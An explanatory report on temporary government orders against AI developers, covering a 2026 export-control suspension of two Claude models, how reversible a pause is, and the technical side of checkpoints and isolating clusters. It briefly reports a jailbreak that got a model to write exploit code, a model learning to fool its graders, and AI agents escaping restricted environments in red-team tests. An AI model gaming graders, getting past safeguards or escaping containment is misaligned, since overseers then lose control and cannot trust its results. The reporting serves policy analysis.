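# Temporary government orders that do lasting damage to AI companies

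## What makes a temporary order reversible

An emergency order is a binding government instruction that takes effect before a court or regulator has fully reviewed it. Agencies use such orders to ground aircraft, stop trains and block exports, and courts review them afterwards. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), finds such powers in almost every field of regulation. In 2026 American officials and legislators proposed extending them to artificial intelligence, in a bill in Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026) and in recommendations in California (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

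An official who signs an emergency order may have only hours to decide and little evidence. The report of danger may be false, or the official may have a motive other than safety. One safeguard is to let officials immediately take actions that can be undone, such as pausing a computation or cutting a data centre off from the network, but require a slower process for permanent ones, such as destroying a model. A court or a successor can then correct a mistaken or abusive order.

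Calling an order reversible lowers the standard of proof for issuing it, because officials then expect it to cost less. Suppose an order would prevent a harm D if a danger is real, the danger is real with probability p, and the order costs L either way. Issuing it makes sense when pD is greater than L, so p must be above L/D. If the possible harm is $10 billion and officials expect a stoppage to cost $100 million, the threshold is 1 per cent. If the stoppage in fact costs $2 billion, because much of the loss remains after the order is lifted, the threshold should have been 20 per cent. Officials who wrongly call an order reversible will therefore stop companies on evidence that does not justify it.

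Waiting can also have irreversible effects. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), authorities would find it much harder to shut down a rogue AI system after it had spread to personal computers than while it ran in a few data centres. Perez therefore wants the law to weigh both the risk of stopping too little and the risk of stopping too much. Limiting fast action to reversible measures is one way to balance these risks, but it works only if the measures really are reversible.

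### What an order would stop

Developers create or improve an AI model through a training run, a continuous computation that lasts weeks or months. The run takes place on a cluster, a set of linked AI chips in one or more data centres. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's full state from which they can restart it after a fault or a pause. Once the model is finished, the company runs it on clusters to answer customers' requests, which is called serving or inference.

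An order can restrict training models or serving them to customers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, describes a regime that bans training above a certain amount of computation and gathers large clusters into monitored data centres. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, inference would need monitoring too, and containing those models would cost far more than never training them. For a company, the difference is mainly timing, since halting a training run delays a product it does not yet sell, while halting service cuts its income the same day. Officials might also isolate a cluster by cutting its outside network links while leaving the hardware in place, in which case outside customers would lose access to any model it serves.

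### Legal, technical and economic reversibility

An order is legally reversible if the government can withdraw it, and most temporary orders easily meet this condition. In *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, written after an Anthropic model returned to service nineteen days into a government suspension, the Atlantic Council counts the ease of undoing executive measures as a weakness, because one administration's rules need not bind the next.

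But a government with the power to withdraw an order may have no duty to do so. *Permanent Emergency*, which compares emergency rule in France and Israel, describes constitutions that assume a return to normal but provide no way to compel it, so that temporariness works "more as a promise than a constraint". An expiry date is a firmer limit. Perez gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue certain orders, lasting up to sixty days, without going to court first. The Cato Institute, in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, proposes a similar limit for AI, under which a governor's declaration of emergency would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days.

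An order is technically reversible if engineers can restore the run, model or cluster to the state it was in before the order. Checkpoints make this plausible for a training run, if engineers have time to save one and nobody deletes it. How a system is stopped also matters. Perez compares this to stopping a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the release that the operators wanted to avoid. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, leaves scheduled tasks and half-finished instructions behind when it halts. Restoring the agent does not recall instructions it has already sent. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specified what a company must preserve or when it may resume.

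An order is economically reversible if, within a stated time after its withdrawal, the company returns to within a stated margin of where it would have been without the order. This condition is the hardest to meet, and it is the easiest to overlook because the company may look intact on the day the order ends. An order can be economically reversible without being technically reversible. If an order destroys a two-day-old training run, engineers cannot restore it, but the company can start again and the loss may make little difference a year later.

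An invented case shows the opposite combination. A developer rents a cluster for $20 million a month under a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity over years, often whether or not the company uses it. The developer is sixty days into a ninety-day training run, and an insurer is waiting to license the finished model for three years at $12 million a year. The government receives a warning about the model, orders a pause, investigates for thirty days, finds nothing and withdraws the order. Engineers resume the run from the last checkpoint, at the step where it stopped. The order was legally and technically reversible, but withdrawing it does not undo the developer's commercial losses. The insurer could not wait and has signed with a rival. The developer had also booked the cluster for its next project, so it spends another $20 million on capacity elsewhere to keep that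 project on schedule.

### Defining lasting damage

Let X0(t) be the company's position without the order and X1(t) its position with the order, both measured t days after the government lifts it. The order is economically reversible to margin e within horizon h if

X0(h) − X1(h) ≤ e × X0(h).

The left-hand side is the lasting damage, which is the loss that remains after the order has ended and the recovery period has passed. The right-hand side is the largest shortfall allowed. With a 5 per cent margin and a one-year horizon, a company passes if at the end of that year it stands at 95 per cent or more of where it would have stood without the order.

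The formula doesn't define "position", and whether an order counts as reversible can depend on the definition. The four measures below compare the invented developer's position on each path one year after the order ends, using invented figures. The order leaves the developer with $32 million less in cash: $20 million for the extra capacity and $12 million for the first year's lost fee. This ignores what it would have cost to serve the insurer.

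| Measure | Without the order | With the order | Shortfall | Reversible at a 5% margin? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $150 million | $118 million | 21% | No | No |
| Market share | 8.00% | 7.52% | 6% | No | Yes |
| Valuation | $2.00 billion | $1.94 billion | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Model quality (test score) | 80 | 80 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

The same thirty days count as harmless or damaging depending on the row and the margin. Model quality shows no loss because the developer spent cash to protect it, so a government that looked only at the model would miss the damage.

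The horizon matters just as much. After four years, the insurer's contract with the rival has ended and the gap in market share may have closed, but the cash gap has grown since the first year to $56 million because the developer has missed three years of fees. If the developer would otherwise have held $600 million by then, the shortfall is about 9 per cent, a smaller proportion than after one year. With a 10 per cent margin, the order has therefore become reversible on the cash measure, even though nobody has repaid the lost money.

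The measure also has to be a positive quantity, which rules out profit for the many young companies that lose money. Suppose the measure is annual profit and the company would have lost $100 million without the order. A margin of 5 per cent then requires it to lose no more than $95 million with the order, so it passes only if the stoppage has improved its results.

### Large losses that heal and small ones that do not

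The size of a loss during a stoppage is a poor guide to whether it will last. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month. An order costs the first $4 million in the month of the stoppage and $2 million the month after, and then its sales return to normal. The second loses only $300,000 a month, but the loss is permanent. Measured by monthly revenue after ninety days, the first company has recovered completely. The second is still 3 per cent short, so it would count as recovered if the test allowed a 5 per cent shortfall but not if it allowed only 2 per cent. After twenty months the second company has also lost $6 million, and from then on its total loss is larger than the first company's.

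Even the first company has not got its $6 million back. Monthly revenue can return to its old level while the cash in the bank stays lower, so a recovery in sales does not mean the company has recovered.

Growth can turn a delay into a persistent loss. If a company doubles in size every T days and an order sets it back by d days with no other effect, it is then smaller than it would have been by a share of 1 − 2^(−d/T). A thirty-day delay leaves a company that doubles every year 5.5 per cent smaller, and one that doubles every 120 days about 16 per cent smaller. While growth continues at that rate, the percentage stays the same and the gap in dollars widens. The gap closes only if the company finds a way to catch up or if growth levels off, as it would in a market with a ceiling. A company that was not growing would show no gap. An order of fixed length therefore does more lasting damage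 to a fast-growing company, other things being equal.

### The path that nobody observes

These examples all stipulate X0, but in a real case nobody observes it, because once the government issues the order, only X1 happens. The official who signs the order knows even less, because on that day X1 is also a forecast.

Applying the test requires an estimate of X0, and each available method has flaws. The company's business plan is detailed, but the company wrote it, perhaps to impress investors, and has every reason to defend it when claiming compensation. Its past growth is harder to dispute, but orders tend to follow an incident or a warning that might have driven customers away even if the government had done nothing. Projecting the earlier trend forward wrongly attributes any such loss to the order. And if the danger was real, the company might have suffered a disaster without the order,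 in which case X0 is lower than X1 and the stoppage left the company better off.

An order that stops only one developer distorts comparisons with its rivals, a method that seems more objective, because the rivals can gain the customers it loses. If customers worth $10 million move from the stopped company to a competitor, the gap between the two widens by $20 million, and an analyst who uses the competitor to estimate what would have happened without the order will report twice the true loss. An industry-wide order removes that distortion but leaves no unaffected company to compare with.

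These errors limit how precise a margin is worth specifying. If honest estimates of X0 differ by 20 per cent, no one can show that a company is 5 per cent below it. A government could then call almost any moderate loss reversible while the company called it permanent, and neither claim could be disproved. Direct records, such as a signed contract with a rival, a bill for idle chips or a resignation letter, are often sounder evidence. They do not give X0, but they show particular losses and how they came about.

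### Five routes to lasting damage

The hypothetical developer was hurt by its computing bills and by damage to its competitive position. A company under such an order keeps paying for capacity while the chips stand idle, and customers who need a working model sign with a competitor that has one. Investors may also postpone a funding round or demand a lower price, and a company that was counting on the money may run short before the order ends. Staff may leave for a rival where they can keep working, taking with them knowledge that no checkpoint contains. These losses can make one another worse, since a company that has spent its cash on idle chips has less bargaining power with investors and less to offer the researchers it wants to keep.

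The last way an order can do lasting damage is by changing how others see the company. Customers, lenders and foreign governments may conclude from the order that the company's models are dangerous, or that the company has fallen out of favour with its own government and could face another order. Some will still believe this after the order is withdrawn, particularly if the government never explains why it acted.

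## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an emergency order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest models from the San Francisco AI developer Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic took both offline for every customer in the world. The department withdrew the order eighteen days after issuing it, and both models came back into service. The order was reversible in that sense, but the models returned on new terms, and nobody can tell from Anthropic's accounts how much business it lost.

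### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding security flaws made wider release too risky (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme.

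Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

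Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details. Fortune (2026) also reports the 90-minute deadline, citing a source familiar with the company. The evidence for the deadline therefore comes from anonymous sources on one side. The deadline applied to the demand made by phone, and the written order arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after it had passed.

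The order took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). "Foreign national" meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they lived in the United States, so it included some of Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such a ban might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

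Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that evening that the company's older models were still available.

### An order without an end date

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first consulting the public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that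 might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The word "interim", which suggests a temporary order, comes from the statute quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that, under the letter, the licence requirement would last until the department sent another letter revising or rescinding it. On that account, the order had no end date, and officials did not present it as temporary. They did tell Anthropic privately that they would lift the restrictions once the company had addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. But the government had no deadline for deciding, and if the talks had failed, no time limit like the Clean Air Act's sixty days would have ended the order.

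Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences to keep serving foreign customers, but it would have needed to know who those customers were, and it says it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people.

No other agency reviewed the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the law required no such review.

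### Release in two stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington the weekend after the order. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department to question its new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. By then Anthropic and the government were talking every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

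The government partly relented on 26 June. Lutnick wrote that the talks had yielded "significant progress" and that organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier that month.

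On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. Some accounts wrongly date the restoration to 18 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, dates it to 30 June, the day the controls ended and one day before the public regained access.

| From | Fable 5 for the public | Mythos 5 for partner organisations | Anthropic's foreign staff |
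|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available | Available to trusted partners | Both models |
| 12 June | Offline | Offline | Neither model |
| 26 June | Offline | Approved list only | Mythos 5 only |
| 1 July | Available | Approved list, with talks on adding more | Both models |

Some of Anthropic's partners waited longer for access than the public did. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, but it was still negotiating with the government over their access.

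### The dispute over the order

The main disagreement is about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", claimed the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. Critics complained that the government had singled out one company, but an official said no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set.

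Anthropic called the finding minor. In its own tests, several less capable models, including two from other developers, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. If those results are right, the order prevented little harm even though the jailbreak was real, because an attacker could have used another model. The harm D in the threshold L/D would then be small, so justifying the order would require stronger evidence.

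Many security specialists took the company's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. According to HEAL Security, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that all software has flaws that need patching and that one more was not a national security crisis.

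But much of this evidence comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison tests and gave Moussouris the report. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government disclosed less. Anthropic says the order did not specify the danger, and when the department allowed Mythos 5 back, Axios could not establish how the company had satisfied the department. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the danger justified the order.

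The sources also conflict over how much warning each side had. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned launch and that nobody objected. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays the stronger claim that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Official approval would have given Anthropic more reason to think its safeguards were adequate, which bears on the charge of carelessness.

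Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. A customer who sends a question to Fable 5 over the internet receives only an answer, not the model. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the department the authority it appeared to assume it already had. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the military-intelligence rule covers specified countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein was more willing to accept the legal basis, at least for the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. But he objected that the order contained no standards, and he called on Congress to supply them.

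Some critics wanted the government to have this kind of power but objected to how it acted. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* comes from a supporter of every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, but it criticizes officials for picking the fastest and least accountable tool available. Rasser blamed the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and of any remedy short of a shutdown. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

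Other commentators were more sympathetic to the government. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought the government might have overreacted but that Anthropic was partly responsible because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take AI's dangers seriously. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, said the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, and rejected the idea that the US government had aimed it at Europe.

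The episode nonetheless alarmed many people in allied countries. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, cited it at the G7 as a warning against relying on American technology, according to the newsletter The State of AI. The think tank CEPA argued that the order had hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. None of these commentators measured how many foreign buyers had switched.

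### What came back changed

Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale with an additional safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Claude model.

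So for some programmers, the product that returned was slightly worse than the one they had lost. Some users also published benchmarks that appeared to show a weaker model. Those results remain unverified. Even if they are correct, Anthropic may not have altered the model, because a test that triggers the classifier more often will partly measure Opus 4.8.

It is unclear how much of this loss the order caused. Anthropic might have tightened its safeguards anyway after Amazon found the jailbreak, though Anthropic considered the finding minor and might have accepted the risk. The loss may also fade, since the company has promised to refine the classifier to block fewer legitimate requests.

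Anthropic also agreed to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It will report significant jailbreaks, set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing capacity for government research. Some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation on testing that began before the order. But according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick cited commitments of this kind as grounds for lifting the controls, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed.

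Ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. After the order, Anthropic had a strong reason to treat review as compulsory. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick announced the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. These commitments did not expire with the order, though a later administration could release the company from them.

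In the prospectus for its planned public offering, Anthropic warned that the government could again take action similar to the June order and that this could damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A prospectus is a poor measure of actual damage, because companies list risks in it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also listed other clashes with the government, including the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, so even a proven loss of trust would be hard to trace to the June order.

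### The company's results before and after

Anthropic's quarterly figures show no obvious damage. Financial Express reports the second- and third-quarter figures from a filing of 2 November. First-quarter revenue is the half-year total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* minus the second-quarter figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | Loss |
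| April to June | $11.56 billion | $974 million profit |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $567 million loss |

The order was in force only in the quarter when Anthropic made a profit, and the company gives another cause for its later loss. Between July and September it took on $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company called these commitments a primary driver of the loss. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report, puts it more mildly, saying they reduced revenue per dollar spent on computing.

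Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at $66.3 billion and $23.29 billion in the same two quarters. Most of its net loss for the year so far came from accounting changes in the value of notes convertible into its shares and similar liabilities, so they don't indicate the order's effect either.

One possible baseline for measuring lasting damage is Anthropic's own forecast. Before the order, the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It beat the revenue forecast by $660 million and the profit forecast by $415 million, probably because the forecast was cautious or demand for the older models grew faster than expected, not because the order helped the company.

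The estimated shortfall depends heavily on how earlier growth is projected. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent between the first quarter and the second. The same percentage rise in the third quarter would have brought it to about $28 billion, $11 billion more than actual revenue. If revenue had instead risen by the same dollar amount, it would have reached $18.4 billion, a shortfall of only $1.4 billion.

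Neither shortfall can be attributed to the order, because growth may have slowed for other reasons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi suggests several, including users' dislike of some recent Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's rival model Astra and a possible seasonal dip. He also mentions concern about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data. Anthropic introduced that policy when it launched Fable 5, so any customers who left over the policy were not lost because of the order.

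A moderate loss could easily go unnoticed in totals of this size. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in an average of about $2.3 billion every eighteen days from all its products. If the order had cost it a tenth of that, the loss would have been about $230 million, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The company beat its own forecast by about three times that amount, but many smaller developers could not survive such a loss.

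Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, its closest competitor, does not help much, because the government also intervened at OpenAI. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. OpenAI may have gained customers from Anthropic's suspension while losing sales of its own new model, and its revenue would combine both effects.

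The circumstances were also unusually favourable to recovery. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and those who needed a Claude model could go back to an older one. Anthropic also had enough money to wait, about $131 billion by thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Eighteen days offline would have been far more dangerous for a developer with one established model and a few months' cash, since it would have lost all its income on the first evening.

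## What happens when a training run is paused or a cluster is isolated

The June order took finished models off the market. An order to pause a training run would leave the company's existing products on sale. Engineers can usually resume a paused run with little lost work, because large training runs already break down several times a day and developers have built their systems to recover. Isolating a cluster affects more people than pausing a run, and it may not stop the training.

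### What a checkpoint contains

At each step of training, the system makes predictions about a batch of data, measures its errors and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce them. To restart a run after step 400,000, engineers need everything that would have affected the next step.

A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, contains the model's weights and the optimiser state, which takes up more space. The optimiser state is a record of past adjustments that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight next. Adam, a widely used method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the software often stores a more precise copy of the weight as well. For a model with 400 billion weights, a typical checkpoint might take up 0.8 terabytes for the weights and 4.8 terabytes for the rest. A company that saved only the weights could still sell the model, but further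 training would be unstable until the software had rebuilt the averages.

The checkpoint also records the run's position in the data, so that the system doesn't repeat or skip any. It stores the random seeds too, which are the starting values the software uses to generate its random choices. Losing the seeds does little harm, since another random order would normally work as well.

Even when a training run resumes from a complete checkpoint, it may not produce exactly the same model as an uninterrupted run. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these differences grow over thousands of steps. The resulting model should still perform about as well. A legal test of technical reversibility should therefore compare performance and ignore small numerical differences.

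### Stopping and restarting a run

In an orderly stop, engineers let the current step finish, save a checkpoint, confirm that they can read it and then release the chips. This can take minutes. If someone cuts the power instead, the run loses all work since the last checkpoint. A sudden stop can also strain the electricity supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training those models, reports that a data centre's power use can swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips start or stop together.

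To restart a training run, engineers reserve enough chips, test them for faults and load the checkpoint. They then run some training steps and check that the model's errors are close to what they were before the stop.

The work lost in an abrupt stop depends on how often engineers save. Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes work whenever a fault occurs. The Young–Daly rule, which John Young derived in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006, balances the two. Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the run. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further share T/(2M). The total,

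C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when T = √(2CM).

If a save takes one minute and failures come every three hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. An abrupt stop then loses about 10 minutes of work on average. Saving and redoing lost work together take up about 10.5 per cent of the run, compared with 18 per cent if engineers saved once an hour. The formula assumes that failures strike at random and that a save takes much less time than the average gap between failures. It leaves out the time needed to restart, which is much the same whatever the interval.

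Three hours is a realistic figure for M, the average time between unexpected interruptions. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and most of those came from faulty hardware. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times because software handled the other faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reported 97 per cent useful time over a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

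Larger clusters fail more often. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted unexpectedly every half-hour. If each save took one minute, engineers would need to save a checkpoint about every eight minutes, and an abrupt stop would lose only about four minutes of work. So developers of very large models have strong reasons of their own to build the equipment that makes a government pause technically reversible.

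### Runs that are harder to resume

These figures apply to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a fixed store of data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks take place in an environment, a computer system in which the model can run code or use websites. A model checkpoint does not normally include the environments, so a sudden stop destroys any attempts in progress.

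If each attempt takes six hours and the attempts start at staggered times, an abrupt stop throws away an average of three hours' work on each unfinished attempt. Engineers could avoid the loss by letting current attempts finish without starting new ones, but the model would then keep acting for up to six more hours. Officials who fear what it might do in that time will have to accept the loss.

An environment may also have changed by the time the run resumes, particularly if it depends on live websites or outside software. Engineers then have to repair it. A three-day setback seems manageable. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, the model it shared with selected organisations in April, was learning to fool its graders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), engineers discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint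 from before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments.

If a training run spans several sites and each holds part of the model, an order against one site stops them all. If each site holds a complete copy and processes different data, the others may be able to continue more slowly. Engineers also have to save every part of the run at the same step, because weights from step 1,000 do not match optimiser state from step 1,010.

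Finally, the chips may no longer be available when the order ends. A company pays for its chips even when they are idle, so during a long pause it has good reason to assign them to another team or rent them out. If a run used 16,000 chips and the company can get back only 12,000, engineers must divide the saved state differently, and thirty days of remaining work will take about forty.

### How isolating a cluster differs

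Cutting a cluster's outside links keeps a model inside from reaching other systems, but it does not necessarily stop the model from running. If the cluster has its own data and storage, training can continue. Officials who want the computation to stop have to order that as well.

| | Pausing one training run | Cutting all of a cluster's outside links |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Stops | May continue |
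| Customers using models on the cluster | Keep their service | Lose it |
| Other tenants | Unaffected | Lose their connections |
| Remote maintenance | Continues | Stops |
| Backups to other sites | Continue | Stop |

The harm to customers and tenants begins immediately. A cloud company may rent parts of one cluster to many businesses, and all of them could lose service because of a warning about someone else's model.

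The loss of maintenance matters more as time passes. At the rate Meta recorded, a large run that continued in isolation for thirty days would have about 230 unexpected interruptions. Software inside the cluster might handle most of them, but only if it does not rely on an outside service, such as one that checks passwords or supplies updates. Staff on site would have to handle the rest.

Isolation also endangers the checkpoints, because new ones exist only inside the cluster, where a fire or storage failure could destroy them all. Copying the latest checkpoint to another site before cutting the links would remove most of that risk. But officials may be isolating the cluster because they fear that someone, or the model itself, will copy the weights out. In that case, they could have staff make a second copy on separate storage in the same building, which protects against a failed disk but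 not a fire.

An emergency order would do less damage if it blocked a suspect model's internet access without cutting off customers, backups or maintenance. This spring, Anthropic set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and in October OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. Both companies kept serving customers.

However, an AI system could escape through any link left open. Before resuming training, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research systems. Some used previously unknown software flaws to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed those flaws, but officials with only hours to act could not run such tests, so they may cut every link because they cannot tell which ones are safe.

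### Acts that cannot be undone

If officials or staff delete a model's weights and nobody has another copy, no one can restore it. Destroying the only key to an encrypted checkpoint is just as final. The hypothetical developer in the first section was sixty days into a ninety-day run. It would lose about ten minutes of work if the run stopped abruptly with a good checkpoint, but all sixty days if the weights were deleted. Repeating those days would produce a similar model at best.

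A pause can lead to the loss of checkpoints even if no one orders their deletion. Checkpoints are so large that companies often set their storage to erase old ones automatically, and a pause order that does not mention storage leaves those settings in place. Environments, task records and training data can be lost in the same way. An order meant to be reversible should therefore require the company to suspend automatic deletion and keep at least two readable copies of these files.

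An order that lets an inspector copy a model's weights can also do permanent damage, even though it may sound milder than an order to stop the model. If someone steals the copy, withdrawing the order will not undo the leak.

### The pauses that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own training in 2026, after incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Anthropic later postponed another run that it said had nothing to do with any incident.

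| Work stopped | Length of the pause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
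| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest | Still on hold in early December |

Resuming work after OpenAI's summer pauses took longer than loading a checkpoint would have. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, but then had to decide case by case which work could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

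OpenAI's largest run may be weaker evidence than it looks that an interrupted run can be resumed. On 18 August the company called it a "planned" run that remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then described it as a paused run that the company had "restarted" on 28 August. Engineers resumed an interrupted computation only if the run had begun before the hold. Otherwise it started late, and there was no checkpoint to restore. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

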